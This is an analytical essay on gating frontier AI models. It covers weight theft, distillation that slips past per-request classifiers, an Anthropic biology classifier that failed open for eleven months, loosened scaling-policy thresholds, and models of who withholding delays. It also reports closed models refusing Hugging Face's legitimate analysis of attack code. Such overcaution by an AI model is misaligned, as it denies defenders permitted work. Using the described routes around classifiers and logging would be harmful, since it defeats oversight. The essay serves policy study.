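Someone who steals a closed model's weights can run it without the classifiers, accounts and logs that surround it, and developers can't promise to prevent a theft. Anthropic's announcement of its February 2026 safety policy cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security strong enough to stop the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

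Anthropic's security standard also doesn't cover theft by sophisticated insiders. The standard already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and in May 2025, the month Anthropic first applied it to its models, the company extended the exemption to all sophisticated insiders. This may be realistic about what the company could prevent, but meeting the standard doesn't show that the weights are safe from its own staff.

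A competitor can also copy a model's abilities by distillation, which means training its own model on the first model's answers, without access to the weights. Each question can be harmless, so a classifier that screens for malware or weapons can let them all through. The operator has to look for suspicious patterns across many requests and accounts instead.

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek showed that distillation works by publishing its R1 model along with six smaller models distilled from it (Commey 2026, *Who Does Withholding Delay?*). DeepSeek was copying its own model, but a competitor could use the same method on someone else's. The copy would have only the safeguards that its new owner chose to add.

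Anthropic (2026) described malicious activity that it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. All the cases involved its less restricted Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and it found none on Fable or Mythos. This is encouraging, but Anthropic can only count the activity it detects, and distillation may look like ordinary use.

The developer and any cloud company that hosts the model are responsible for protecting the weights and watching for distillation. Once a copy exists, neither can repair it, so only its new owner can control access to it.

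### Safeguards that fail open

A gate fails open if it lets everything through when one of its parts breaks. OpenAI's Control Room is built to fail closed, so the output of frontier models stops if the system goes down.

Anthropic's biology classifiers failed open for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026, on the platforms where contractors chat with its models and rate the answers. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. The Next Web reports that a setting meant for internal use had turned off both blocking and logging, so reviewers never received any suspicious conversations.

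Outside companies had vetted the contractors, and Anthropic conceded that a malicious person could probably have got hired at one of those companies. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything the contractors and staff had typed, and the model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk.

| Source of the flagged conversations | Number |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 |
| Contractors paid to attack the model | 378 |
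| Other contractors | 62 |

Staff read all 62 conversations in the last group and a random 30 from the contractors paid to attack the model. The staff found no clear misuse, though a handful of the conversations could have had both good and bad uses. Anthropic concluded that the fault was very unlikely to have increased the real-world risk.

That is probably right, but the evidence has limits. Nobody would have read a cleverly disguised request that Sonnet 5 missed, and an attacker hired to test the model would have had a good excuse for asking harmful questions. Anthropic said the discovery made it more likely that there are other faults it doesn't know about. It also raised its estimate of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low", because the original assessment hadn't considered these platforms.

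Designing a gate to fail closed protects against crashes, but it may not have helped here because the classifiers hadn't crashed. The software was following a setting that exempted this traffic. A better protection would be to send a known harmful request through every route each day and alert staff if the gate doesn't block it. Exemptions should also expire unless someone renews them, so that a forgotten setting can't last eleven months.

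Failing closed can also do harm, because a broken classifier could cut off a hospital in the middle of its work. For a model like Fable 5, a reasonable compromise is to send requests to a weaker model until the classifier works again.

### Rules loosened before they bind

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the framework that governs its release decisions. Earlier versions required stricter safeguards once a model reached a certain level of dangerous ability. Critics say the rewrite removed Anthropic's commitment to pause on its own if it couldn't provide those safeguards. In April, Anthropic clarified that it was still free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, which is much weaker than a commitment to pause.

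Anthropic (2026) gives three main reasons for the change:

- The thresholds were harder to apply than it had expected. Its models passed most quick biology tests, which made it hard to argue that the risk was low, but the tests weren't strong evidence that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.
- Governments had moved slowly on AI safety and were giving priority to competitiveness and growth.
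- One company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone, as the RAND report suggested. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also requires a public roadmap of safety goals and a report on the models' risks every three to six months. Anthropic will grade its own progress on the roadmap. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research group GovAI, notes that the company describes the roadmap's goals as "no hard commitments".

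Anthropic's first reason is a good argument for better tests and clearer thresholds. Its third reason is a weaker argument for dropping a promise to pause, because such a promise matters most when adequate safeguards are impossible. Anthropic could reply that pausing alone would let less careful companies take the lead, which is a serious point but was just as true when the company made the promise.

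The new policy does have one clear benefit. In one of the new risk reports, Anthropic disclosed more than it had to about the eleven-month classifier fault. thezvi was initially sceptical of the reports but now welcomes them for this reason.

A smaller change is a clearer example of a rule loosened before it could constrain the company. On 26 May, two weeks before launching Fable 5, Anthropic narrowed its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons from models that could "significantly help" attackers to models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. In August, it reported that its models might give relevant attackers significant help but didn't meet the new threshold.

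Anthropic says the new wording better matches the threat it is worried about, and it may be right that scarce expertise is the main obstacle for attackers. thezvi finds it reasonable to treat this as the main scenario but worries about ignoring the others. thezvi also expects any leading developer to change its threshold when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. thezvi would let a company relax its rules on good evidence, but would require much stronger evidence when a decision is pending. One safeguard would be to apply a looser threshold only to models the company hasn't started testing.

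Since April, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint members of the company's board, has had the power to request an outside review of the risk reports. It hadn't requested one by August.

### How far behind are open models?

All these failures involve people getting around a gate, but an attacker may not need to if an ungated model offers the same help. Anthropic made this argument when weaker models matched what Amazon's researchers had got from Fable 5.

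In July 2026, AISI estimated that the best open-weight models performed about as well in cyber tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months in its 2025 tests. Commey also reports AISI's estimates that, at advertised prices, one long hacking exercise costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

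The estimate covers only cyber abilities, and part of it is based on only a few exercises. It also may not apply to an unusually large advance. For example, thezvi describes the step from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview as worth several ordinary releases.

Not everyone who can download a model can run it. The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 in July, but recommends running it on at least 64 specialised chips. A small hospital couldn't afford that many, though a well-funded criminal group might. Either could instead pay an inference provider to run the model, if one would accept them as a customer.

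### Who does a closed gate delay?

Commey's paper is a mathematical model of what happens when a developer withholds a model. It considers sophisticated attackers such as state agencies, opportunistic attackers with few resources, and defenders. Sophisticated attackers and defenders who are shut out look for a substitute, which they might get by theft, by distillation or from a competitor's release. If a group finds substitutes at a rate of λ per year, the share that has one after t years is

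1 − e^(−λt)

Commey assumes, for illustration, that sophisticated attackers find substitutes for a withheld model at a rate of 0.95 per year and defenders at 0.70. After a year, about 61% of the attackers and 50% of the defenders would have a substitute. Publishing the model at the start would have made a difference to the remaining 39% of attackers and 50% of defenders. When attackers find substitutes faster, as here, withholding the model holds back a larger share of defenders than of attackers.

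But this doesn't show that the developer should publish the weights. Opportunistic attackers would find few substitutes on their own, so a public release would give them nearly the full ability. Sophisticated attackers might also do more damage with the model than defenders could prevent, and nobody can recall published weights.

To weigh these effects, Commey gave each of four policies a welfare score, which is its total benefits minus its total harms. The table shows the scores under Commey's main assumptions and how often each policy came first across 2,048 combinations of assumptions.

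| Policy | Welfare score (higher is better) | Share of combinations in which it was best |
|---|---|---|
| Selected defenders first, then public release | −1.07 | 31.3% |
| Open weights with default safeguards | −1.11 | 43.6% |
| Controlled access | −1.46 | 18.3% |
| Open weights with minimal safeguards | −1.96 | 6.8% |

Controlled access was best in 7.7% of combinations with a narrower range of assumptions and in 32.3% with a wider range. These percentages aren't probabilities, because Commey chose the assumptions instead of measuring them. The conditions that favored each option are more informative. Controlled access did best when opportunistic misuse was severe and sophisticated attackers were slow to find substitutes. Open weights with safeguards did better when many independent defenders could make good use of the model.

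Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that when people lose access and have no supervised alternative, some will turn to unofficial tools, foreign providers or copies on their own machines, where nobody can monitor them. A restriction could then reduce what governments and developers can see without reducing the risk by much. Gomes is especially concerned about poorer countries, since most can't train a frontier model and depend on open weights for AI they control themselves.

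The evidence for this displacement is mostly indirect. Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted AI chips, and a survey in which 69% of security leaders knew or suspected that employees were using banned AI tools. This evidence shows that people get around restrictions, but not how many would do so to get access to a dangerous model, or how much harm they would cause.

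Gomes accepts that open weights also let people remove safeguards, and proposes building controls into the chips that run the models. Gomes also considers combining restriction with a supervised alternative, such as subsidised access to a monitored service, and expects this to keep more users where someone can audit them. The trusted access schemes at Anthropic and OpenAI offer some of this to defenders, but not to the people they turn away.

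### Does a closed gate only burden honest users?

Hugging Face's response to the July break-in is the best example of the burden. Its staff had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, but the closed models they tried refused to process real attack code. They finished the analysis with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model they ran on their own machines, which also kept the evidence in-house. Hugging Face still recommended keeping the closed models' safeguards and having a vetted open model ready as a backup.

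The claim that a closed gate burdens only honest users would be true if:

- an ungated model could do the same dangerous task, and not merely get a similar score on a benchmark
- the attackers whom the gate would otherwise stop could find that model, run it and use it well
- honest users couldn't easily get an exception or switch to another model.

The usual reply is that even a few months' delay lets defenders patch their systems first. They can certainly find a lot of flaws in that time. By late April, Mozilla had used Mythos Preview to find and patch 271 flaws in Firefox. But the delay helps only if defenders finish the work before attackers get a similar model. Commey gives the chance of this as

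μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here τ is the head start in years, μ is the rate at which defenders put protection in place, and λ is the rate at which sophisticated attackers find a substitute. The table applies the formula to head starts of four and seven months, the two ends of AISI's estimated range, using Commey's attacker rate of λ = 0.95.

| Average time defenders need | Four-month head start | Seven-month head start |
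|---|---|---|
| One month | 91% | 93% |
| About five months | 50% | 63% |
| Two years | 13% | 20% |

The defenders' speed matters far more than three extra months of delay. A browser company that can write a patch and send it to users within weeks would benefit a lot from either head start. The woman who maintains the shop's website would benefit only if the supplier of her software fixed the flaw and she installed the update in time. The reply therefore holds only if the selected defenders protect people who never got access, and sophisticated attackers don't steal or copy the model first.

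Nobody has measured these rates for real attackers and defenders. In July 2026, the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that passes flaws found with AI to the people who can fix them, but it published no figures on how quickly they fix them. Developers also have a commercial reason to claim that withholding a model gives defenders time, since closed access brings in revenue whether or not anyone uses that time well. They should therefore publish how many of the flaws found through their restricted releases have been patched, and how long the patches took to reach users.

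On the current evidence, a cyber gate is worth the burden it puts on honest users mainly while the model can do something that ungated models can't and defenders are using the delay. Commey suggests reviewing the decision when a comparable open-weight model appears, when models become much cheaper to run, or when promised protections don't arrive. A biology gate needs a separate assessment. AISI's lag estimate doesn't cover biology, and a few months' head start would achieve less because defenders can't protect people from a new disease as quickly as they can patch a browser. But the possible harm is greater and harder to reverse, which is a reason to keep the gate closed for longer.
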